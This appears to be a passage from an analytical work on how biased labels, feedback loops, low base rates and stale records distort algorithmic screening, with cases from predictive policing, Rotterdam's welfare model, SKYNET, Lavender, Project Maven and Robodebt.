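Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with drug data for Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for a 2016 study. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a district chosen at random had 7. Estimates based on public health surveys put daily drug incidents in the two districts at 3.69 and 2.36. The recorded incidents therefore differed by a factor of 87, and the estimated incidents by a factor of 1.6. Patrols in proportion to drug use would send 61% of officers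 to the district with more records. In the simulation, where records expired at random over 1,000 days, nearly all officers ended up there.

Including crimes that residents report reduces the error, because reports come in from both districts wherever the officers are. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the researchers' formula sends about 66% of patrols to the busier Oakland district, which is five percentage points too many, compared with 39 without the reports. But this assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, and drug use often has no victim to call the police. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial system, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents.

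Their correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. After finding one, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the two colours differ. This drops each incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to its district. In the two-district example, 60 patrols in A find 6 incidents and 40 patrols in B find 4. Dropping 60% of A's and 40% of B's leaves 2.4 in each, which matches the equal crime rates. With p as A's share of patrols, the chances of adding a ball are p(1 − p)λ_A for A and p(1 − p)λ_B for B, so new balls are added in proportion to the districts' crime rates.

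The filter works on the data going into a system, so a police force could apply it without changing the software. In simulated years of PredPol, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones varied around the right value. However, the filter adjusts only for the number of patrols. If officers stop more people per patrol in one district, or residents of another seldom call the police, that distortion remains, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the filter might then fail. Forecasts also improve slowly for a district that gets hardly any patrols. The evidence for the filter comes from mathematics and simulation, not from use by a police force.

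### Arrest as a label for offending

Courts also use arrest data to score people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools in pretrial release decisions. Developers want to predict whether a person will commit another crime, but they usually train and test the tools on whether police arrest the person again. Police find drug and traffic offences largely by looking for them, and there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these offences.

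Defenders of these tools reply that arrests for serious violence depend much less on where police look. Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein, for instance, concluded in 2018 that arrest statistics for violent offences could be an almost racially unbiased measure of offending. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, set out three arguments for this view:

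- The racial mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys roughly matches the racial mix of people arrested.
- Several studies of violent crimes known to police found lower arrest rates for Black offenders than for White ones.
- Police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent crime than for a minor one.

They then tested the claim on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

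| Offence | Incidents | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

These figures support the defenders on one point, because they show no sign that police arrest Black violent offenders more readily than White ones. For murder and rape, the gap within states averaged only two percentage points. But the gaps for robbery and assault are large, and they run in the opposite direction from the one critics of arrest data usually expect.

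Most of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and police recorded 89% of the offenders as Black. In and around Nashville, the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each of these places, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate lowered the state's arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

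The researchers could not determine why agencies with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Agencies may also record crimes differently, and some may leave out incidents that led to no arrest. The researchers used a regression on the details of each incident to try to isolate the effect of race, but the size and even the sign of the estimate changed depending on which crimes they included. They concluded that no single estimate would be reliable.

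Differences in arrest rates between cities matter for a risk tool even if police treat everyone within a city alike. A person who commits a simple assault that comes to police attention has a 26% chance of arrest in Memphis and a 54% chance in Nashville. A model trained on both cities' arrests could score the person in Nashville at about twice the risk for the same conduct. It would also understate the risk of reoffending for people who commit rape, since few of those incidents lead to an arrest. Trying to remove bias from the scores using only arrest data could increase the error in predicting offences.

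The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for murder, where most known offenders face arrest and the rate varies little by race. But murders make up about 0.3% of the incidents in the study and simple assaults 77%, so a broad label such as "arrest for a violent offence" would consist mostly of crimes for which arrest depends heavily on place. A label based on rape arrests would treat the two racial groups almost equally but still miss most rapes. The police data also cover only offences reported to the police. Fogliato and colleagues cite a national survey estimate that victims reported about two in five violent victimisations in 2019, so the true share of offences that end in arrest is lower than the table suggests. Some of the people arrested will also have been innocent, and the data cannot identify them.

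### How an extra feature can make a prediction worse

If policing varies by neighbourhood, a developer might include each person's neighbourhood in the model to account for this. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that adding such a feature can make the model worse at predicting the target, even though it generally improves prediction of the label.

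An example with invented numbers shows why:

1. Adam lives in an area where police make an arrest for one offence in two, and Ben in an area where they make one for every four. Each has four past arrests.
2. Adam's arrests therefore stand for about 8 offences, and Ben's for about 16.
3. Suppose that neighbourhood has no effect on how much people offend, that the average for people like them is 12 offences, and that each man moves halfway back towards it. Adam will commit about 10 more offences, and Ben about 14.
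4. At the same policing rates, Adam can expect 5 more arrests and Ben 3.5.

A model that uses only past arrests gives the two men equal scores. A model that also uses the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for Adam, but a judge who takes its score as a forecast of crime will expect Adam to commit more crime than the other man, when Adam is likely to commit less. Past arrests depend on both offending and policing, so among people with the same number of arrests, those who are policed more heavily tend to have offended less.

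The general result compares two models of the label Y, one that uses features X and one that uses X and an additional feature Z. When a developer adds Z, the mean squared error on the target changes by

G − 2C

G is the improvement in predicting the label from adding Z to a model that already uses X, and it is never negative. C measures how much the larger model's predictions move with the target among people with the same X. Adding Z improves prediction of the target only if C is more than half of G. If the label differs from the target only by independent noise, C equals G, and Z helps predict the target as much as it helps predict the label. If C is zero or negative, any improvement in predicting the label makes prediction of the target worse. For a single feature with a linear effect, this happens whenever Z is related to the label in one direction and to the target in the other, among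 people with the same X.

Developers can calculate G from their data, but they cannot calculate C without the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, with and without an indicator for a heavily policed area. They did not know who had actually reoffended, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and the model with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The choice of model therefore depends heavily on an assumption about behaviour, and the simulation does not establish which assumption is true.

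The researchers' medical test is stronger because the data include a measure of need. Using the synthetic patient data from the hospital study, they trained two models to predict spending, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients. The researchers removed both types of input together, so the comparison cannot show how much each removal contributed.

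### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and its training data, and examined them with the magazine WIRED. The model computed a score from 315 variables, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions, and each year the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements, and others had investigators come into their homes and count their toothbrushes.

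The labels came from earlier investigations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), republished from WIRED, reports that the training data covered 12,707 people the city had investigated, half of whom had broken a rule. When the city investigated people at random, it found a breach in about 21% of cases. Like the benefit office's overpayments, the label mixed honest mistakes with deliberate fraud.

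Because the city ranked people and took those at the top, an inflated average would do limited harm if it only raised everyone's score. The greater danger is that the city may have chosen different groups for investigation in different ways. Its training data mixed random checks, anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, such as one covering all the young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports gives a hypothetical case in which tips uncover more fraud than theme investigations and women come to the city's attention mainly through tips. The model would then associate being a woman with fraud, even if men and women broke the rules equally often.

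Nobody outside the city can tell whether this happened, because Rotterdam withheld the labels and did not reveal how it had selected each person. The journalists could only test how changing the inputs affected the scores. When they changed everyone's Dutch-language variables from strong to poor, about 2.2 times as many people scored above the threshold for investigation. This is good evidence that the model treated people with poor Dutch as riskier, but it cannot show whether they broke the rules more often. The evidence on age is more damaging, because youth raised scores more than any other characteristic, yet the data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

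Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and the new data included people the model had selected, so a feedback loop was possible. Any such loop was weaker than in the urn model because the city continued to investigate some people at random and others by theme. The random cases could also have served as a test set if the city had kept track of them. According to a City of Rotterdam council document, these re-examinations were also meant to review the person's situation and any need for support. They may therefore have changed later outcomes as well as recorded current ones.

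In its own evaluation, the city found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, it would rise from 21% to about 32%, and about two-thirds of the people flagged would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the city's figure is right. But a breach could be an unreported change of address, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the model found fraud.

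Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. External auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data could bias the results, according to a companion story from the Pulitzer Center. In March 2023 the city was still developing a replacement.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In child welfare, selective labels and intervention effects occur together. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to help staff decide which ones to investigate. The county introduced it in 2016 and was still using it in 2023. Its developers wanted to assess what they called "latent risk", the risk of maltreatment before the county steps in, but no database contains it.

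The version that Chouldechova and colleagues described in 2018 instead predicted two events recorded within two years of a call. If the county investigated the call, the label was whether the child went into foster care. If it did not, the label was whether someone reported the child again.

Placement in foster care is an official decision, so a model trained on it partly predicts what the authorities will do. It is also a selective label, because the agency observes it only in families it has investigated. Intervention effects can distort it too, because if the county's help keeps a dangerous household together safely, the file looks the same as if there had never been any danger. A new report depends on someone making a call, and families in frequent contact with teachers, doctors and caseworkers may have more potential callers than equally troubled families who are rarely seen.

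Child-welfare agencies may also record whether they substantiated an allegation, whether they accepted the family for services, and whether the child went to hospital. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one such outcome and checking how well its scores predict the others. The check is weak if all the outcomes come from the same agency, because a family under close watch is more likely to have all of them on file. Hospital admission is more informative, since a seriously injured child is likely to reach a hospital whether or not a caseworker is watching. But like murder in the arrest data, it covers only a small part of what the agency wants to find, and a neglected child may never need to go to hospital.

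## Rare targets and few confirmed cases

In Rotterdam, about one in five random checks found a breach, so investigators would have been right fairly often without a model. When a security service searches a whole country's phone records for a few couriers, its targets may be one person in 10,000 or fewer, and it may have confirmed only a handful of them. When targets are this rare, most flags are wrong even if the system is good, and having so few confirmed cases makes it hard to measure how good the system is.

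### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a system screens 500,000 people, of whom 1% are true targets. It detects 90% of the targets and flags 2% of everyone else.

1. The population contains 5,000 targets and 495,000 other people.
2. The system flags 90% of the 5,000 targets, which gives 4,500 right flags.
3. It flags 2% of the 495,000 others, which gives 9,900 wrong flags.
4. Of the 14,400 people it flags, 4,500 are targets, so its precision is about 31%.

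For a population of N, the number of right flags is N × base rate × detection rate, and the number of wrong flags is N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. Precision is the right flags divided by all flags, so N cancels out:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The table applies the same system to populations of 500,000 with different base rates.

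| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45,000 | 9,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 4,500 | 9,900 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 450 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 9,999 | 0.4% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row because nearly everyone is a non-target in each one. At a base rate of 1%, detecting every target would raise precision only to 34%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 48%. To reach 90% precision with the original detection rate, the system could flag only about one non-target in 1,000.

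The original system is 97.9% accurate because it classifies 489,600 of the 500,000 people correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. Precision can also be misleading if developers test on a sample with a far higher share of targets than the population has. Tested on 1,000 known targets and 1,000 other people, the original system would flag 900 targets and 20 others, giving a measured precision of about 98%.

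Low precision matters less if a flag only leads to another check. Suppose a second test uses independent evidence and has the same error rates. Of the 14,400 flagged people, it would keep 4,050 targets and 198 others, for a precision of 95%. But an analyst who rechecks the same phone records gains much less, because an innocent person whose records resemble a target's will look suspicious again.

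### SKYNET and seven known couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced this problem in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which NSA analysts describe a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts had metadata for about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. This included details such as a phone's calls and the masts it connected to, but not what anyone said. They wanted to find phones that were used like those of a few known couriers.

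The target was a person's role in al-Qaeda, and the proxy was how a phone moved and how its owner used it. The courier model had 80 features. A second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, lists behaviour that the wider programme looked for:

- travel between particular cities, overnight trips, visits to airports, and repeated visits to places of interest
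- little use of the phone, or incoming calls only
- frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and frequent switching off
- contacts in common with other people, and journeys made alongside them

All of these can have innocent explanations. A lorry driver may visit the same cities every week, and someone short of money may use a phone only for incoming calls.

The analysts had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identifiers from known couriers, though not necessarily from seven people. They held out one pair at a time, trained a model to distinguish the other six from randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and checked how it scored the held-out pair. They assumed the random phones belonged to non-targets. They reported the false positive rate at the threshold where the model missed half the couriers. The last column of the table multiplies that rate by 55 million.

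| Method | Training examples | False positive rate | Wrong flags among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | Known couriers | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest | Known couriers and phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Even the best of these rates implies low precision. Nobody knows how many couriers there were, but if 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the last model would flag 50 of them along with about 4,400 other phones, so about 1% of its flags would be right. Half the flags would be right only if Pakistan had about 8,800 couriers with phones. The analysts could avoid most of the wrong flags by examining only the highest-scoring phones, but then they would also miss more couriers.

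The stated rates are uncertain. If a model finds four out of seven couriers, a standard 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 18% to 90%. A false positive rate of 0.008% amounts to only eight phones in a test set of 100,000. The assumption that random phones belong to non-targets is much safer, because if the country had 100 couriers, a random draw of 100,000 phones would probably include none of theirs.

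The extra training examples also had less reliable labels. To get them, analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report may not belong to a courier. Filtering by travel also built one of the model's main features into its label, since couriers with unremarkable travel patterns could not enter the training data this way. The false positive rate fell, but the mean reciprocal rank got slightly worse, dropping from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking.

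To test the final model on real data, the analysts counted how many high-scoring phones the NSA had already "tasked", or selected for surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500, compared with an average of 0.64 in a random 500. This suggests that the model's ranking partly matched the NSA's existing suspicions. It is weaker evidence that the model found couriers, because the NSA may have tasked the phones for other reasons, or because of the same travel patterns. The analysts wrote that the number made them think they were "on the right track", and elsewhere called it "hopefully indicative" of good performance.

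The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. According to a university archive's entry for the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), the presentation labels him a member of a terrorist group based on this travel. The slide also gives him a number in TIDE, a US government database of terrorism suspects, so the label may have had another basis. Either way, a reporter who covers militants may travel to the same places as a courier, and phone metadata is a poor way to tell them apart.

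How the US government used the scores is disputed. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the training. The analysts avoided the crudest mistake, which is to test a model on the same couriers it learned from, but seven examples were too few for a reliable test.

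The claim about deaths has less support. The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* connects SKYNET with a 2014 remark by a former director of the CIA and the NSA, "we kill people based on metadata." The remark is evidence that metadata contributed to killings, but it doesn't show that SKYNET's scores did. Neither set of courier slides connects a score to a strike. The slides present their results as preliminary, and the second set describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises travel reports.

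### How Lavender reportedly learned who was a militant

The allegations about Israel's Lavender system concern actual strikes and come from an investigation published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its partner outlet Local Call. Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for the investigation, *Lavender*. All six had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets. They told him that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

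The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as militants. Its spokesperson described the systems as auxiliary tools for officers and said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. Abraham's sources disputed this account of verification and described a check lasting seconds. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the military has acknowledged something like Lavender only in general terms, as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources." *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test such claims without access to the military's systems. The allegations are serious because the sources have direct experience, but no outside researcher has published the model, its training data or its test results.

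Its features are therefore partly inferred. Human Rights Watch draws on a 2021 book in which Yossi Sariel, head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, describes a very similar "target machine". In the book, signs of suspicion include social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeated changes of phone or address, which many civilians also make during a war.

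There is more direct evidence about the training method. In a February 2023 presentation, Unit 8200's head of data science described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. It used *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which a model learns from some confirmed members and a large group of people whose status nobody has established. Suppose the confirmed members are a random selection of all members. Then

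P(confirmed | X) = c × P(member | X)

where c is the share of members whom the military has already identified. Because c is the same for everyone, it lowers all the scores in proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the method can work without any confirmed non-members.

But c may not have been the same for everyone. A senior officer told Abraham that the military did not know who the junior operatives were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. If so, c was high for commanders and low for junior members, and a junior member could get a low score because he did not resemble the people already on file. This is the selective labels problem again, with past surveillance in place of past arrests. Human Rights Watch says the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too harsh for positive-unlabelled learning in general, but it is fair if nobody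 has checked whether the confirmed members represent the rest.

Some of the confirmed "members" may also have been civilians. A source who worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. If a model learns to treat a rescue worker's call pattern as a sign of membership, it will give higher scores to other people with similar patterns.

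Abraham's sources said the system wrongly flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose communications resembled those of militants. It also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. The senior officer said most of the errors occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Better training labels would not prevent this, because the model might have been right about the phone's previous owner. The error came from identifying people by their phones, which Human Rights Watch considers especially unreliable in a conflict.

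### What a 10% error rate could mean

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets. They found that it had identified Hamas members with 90% accuracy, and about two weeks into the war the military approved its general use. Abraham also writes that the system makes what officers regard as "errors" in about 10% of cases. A "10% error" could mean several things:

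| Possible meaning | Consequence with 2.3 million people scored and 37,000 flagged |
|---|---|
| 10% of the flags are wrong | 3,700 people wrongly flagged |
| The system flags 10% of non-members | More than 200,000 wrong flags, far more than the total number of flags |
| The system misclassifies 10% of everyone | 230,000 errors, including at least 193,000 members it missed |
| The system misses 10% of members | No information about how many flags are wrong |

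The first meaning fits best because staff sampled from the people Lavender had selected, so precision would be 90%. About 3,700 of the 37,000 names would then be wrong. Since there were more than two million non-members, the false positive rate would be about 0.16%. At a rate of 0.5%, more than 11,000 names would be wrong, or about 30% of the list. The false positive rate must therefore be extremely low for a system that searches a whole population to reach 90% precision.

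Sampling error is a minor concern compared with the other doubts about the estimate. With a random sample of 300, an estimate of 10% has a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, which means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names out of 37,000.

The staff may have checked the names against the same intelligence that produced the scores. If a file wrongly linked a man to a militant's phone, someone rechecking that file could repeat the mistake. Abraham's account doesn't establish what evidence the staff used, or whether they knew each person's score when they judged the case.

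The threshold also changed after the check. The senior officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Lower-scoring names are normally less reliable, so a precision figure measured at one threshold does not apply to a lower one. If 20,000 names were 90% correct and a lower threshold added 17,000 names that were 60% correct, precision for all 37,000 would be about 76%.

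The definition of a member changed too. Abraham describes the 90% in one place as the share who belonged to Hamas, and the remaining 10% elsewhere as people who did not belong to its armed wing. These are different standards, because Hamas also governed Gaza through ministries with civilian staff. Suppose that out of 100 flagged people, 70 are fighters, 20 are police officers or civil defence workers, and 10 have no connection with Hamas. The error rate is 10% if everyone affiliated with Hamas counts as a member, and 30% if only fighters do. The senior officer said that the military at times applied a broader definition, and that the machine then began flagging police and civil defence workers who posed no danger to soldiers.

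Membership also doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target, since the law of war presumes that people are civilians. One of Abraham's sources asked whether the term "Hamas operative" covers someone who helps the organisation without pay, or someone who left it years ago. Such a person may have a strong statistical association with Hamas and still be a civilian. Human Rights Watch adds that Israel applies the word "terrorist" broadly, and has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. Human Rights Watch has no evidence that such definitions shaped Lavender's training data, but warns that they would bias the results if they did.

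A positive result from the manual check would therefore show at most that the checkers agreed with the system about affiliation. It could not show that 90% of the people on the list were lawful targets unless the checkers had also checked for that.

### Maven's detections and civilian deaths in Somalia

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with a narrower task than scoring a population for membership. Its first algorithms searched drone footage for people, vehicles and other objects. As with the student's bag of crisps, each object usually has a correct identification, so accuracy is easier to measure than it is for membership scores.

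Project Maven's early accuracy was poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, recounts that special forces in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use from it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites the book as reporting that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Developers had first trained the models on Somali footage, so this figure may not apply to Somalia. These figures all describe software first fielded in December 2017 and can't be used to judge Maven's current performance.

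A correct detection can also lead to a mistaken strike. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were agricultural labourers on their way home from work. The friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was to treat it as a threat.

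Shabibi's article also compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. Airwars, which collects reports of strikes and civilian casualties, published the article with The Intercept in November 2026. The article counts the strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. The table gives the article's numbers as Bot Mutiny reports them, and deaths per strike calculated from those numbers.

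| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine out of 64 to 31 out of 153, but this rise is less certain. By a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

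The comparison cannot show how much of the change was due to Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration relaxed the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

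The date of Maven's arrival is also a poor proxy for its use. If operators disconnected the software at first, some strikes counted as "after Maven" took place without it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from a large sample. A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, or compare Somalia with a region where the rules changed at the same time but Maven arrived later.

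Even the number of civilian deaths depends on who counts. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs the operations in Somalia, acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks, a woman and a child in April 2018. By that count, the study would compare zero casualties with two. The command's internal documents recorded seven reports from the first half of 2019, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. By 2026 the command had acknowledged six civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated up to 170 in 103 suspected incidents, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*, which cites the Guardian. Airwars depends on reports from a country at war, so its figures could also change with how many incidents become public.

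The numbers support Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. They don't rule out a benefit, because under the relaxed rules, deaths per strike might have risen further without Maven.

### The case that better detection spares civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that many civilians die because people misread a scene, miss someone in it or mix up two locations. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) bases this argument on an analysis of thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In one incident it describes, a pilot wrongly connected information about a threat with a location occupied by civilians and friendly forces, and attacked it. Software that compared the two locations might have caught the mistake.

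Kraus reports similar arguments from people who worked on Maven. One claimed that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another argued that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he witnessed in 2011. In one case of real use, during a raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human observer had seen. The software could therefore add information, but the military could use the same ability to avoid a civilian or to find another target.

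Such evidence identifies errors that AI might prevent, but it doesn't measure how many AI has prevented or how many new ones it causes. An article in Lawfare, written after the American strike on an Iranian elementary school, argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and blames the military's process for selecting targets. Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software platform, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but it is defending its own product.

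The argument is strongest for systems that look for civilians. Clear footage can often show whether there are children in a courtyard, but less often whether a man belongs to an armed group. False positives also do less harm. If a civilian detector has a precision of 30%, seven of every ten warnings are unnecessary, but the usual result is a delayed or cancelled strike. If a system that selects people to attack had the same precision, seven of every ten people it selected would not be true targets. The dangerous error for a warning system is missing civilians, particularly if commanders treat the absence of a warning as proof that no civilians are there.

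Better detection can also lead to more attacks. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could encourage decision-makers to strike more often, and RUSI assesses that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had more to do with speed than accuracy. If a system halved civilian deaths per strike but strikes increased as much as they did in Somalia, total civilian deaths would still rise by about 20%.

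## Old or mismatched records taken as present fact

A screening system can go wrong without any model making a prediction. An office may simply look up a person or a place in a database and treat the entry as true today, although somebody made it years earlier or for another purpose. The entry is then a proxy for the present fact, and it can fail in three ways:

- A *stale* record was true when someone made it, but the facts have changed since.
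- An *averaged* record gives a total for a long period, and an office reads it as the value for every part of that period.
- A *wrongly matched or incomplete* record belongs to someone else, or lacks an event that would change its meaning.

Stale entries accumulate even in a carefully kept database. If a share h of entries goes out of date each year, the chance that an entry which was right t years ago is still right is

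(1 − h)^t

If h is 2%, 87% of entries are still correct after seven years and 82% after ten. A database of 1,000 ten-year-old entries would contain about 180 errors, even if every entry was correct when it was recorded. Comparing the entries with the original paperwork would not reveal these errors.

### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they under-reported their earnings, going back to the financial year 2010–11. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The government divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

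Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 on benefit with no income. Their income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that a simplified benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
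| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,200 |

A second person with the same yearly income might have drawn the benefit during the 13 fortnights of work and concealed the job. That person would have been entitled to nothing and would owe the full A$7,800, but averaging would again produce a debt of A$5,200. Averaging cannot distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one because both have the same yearly income and the same number of fortnights on benefit.

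Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady. The government applied it to people claiming unemployment benefits, who often move in and out of work, so it was especially likely to fail.

A mismatch between tax and benefit records was a reasonable ground for asking questions, but under Robodebt the department left recipients to show that the averaged income figure was wrong, often for jobs they had held years earlier. Someone who had thrown away old payslips or never saw the letter could end up with a debt because the department had received no evidence against it.

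The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is about A$4,000 per person. The debts were unlawful because the government had no lawful basis for claiming them. Some of these people may have owed money, but an average could not show which ones.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found in July 2023 that income averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The report's overview, quoted by Australia's prime minister, Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, describes Robodebt as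 "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

People had successfully challenged the calculation long before then. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the country's administrative appeals tribunal struck down averaging in many decisions while the scheme was running. Those decisions helped the people who appealed, but the government kept using averaging for others.

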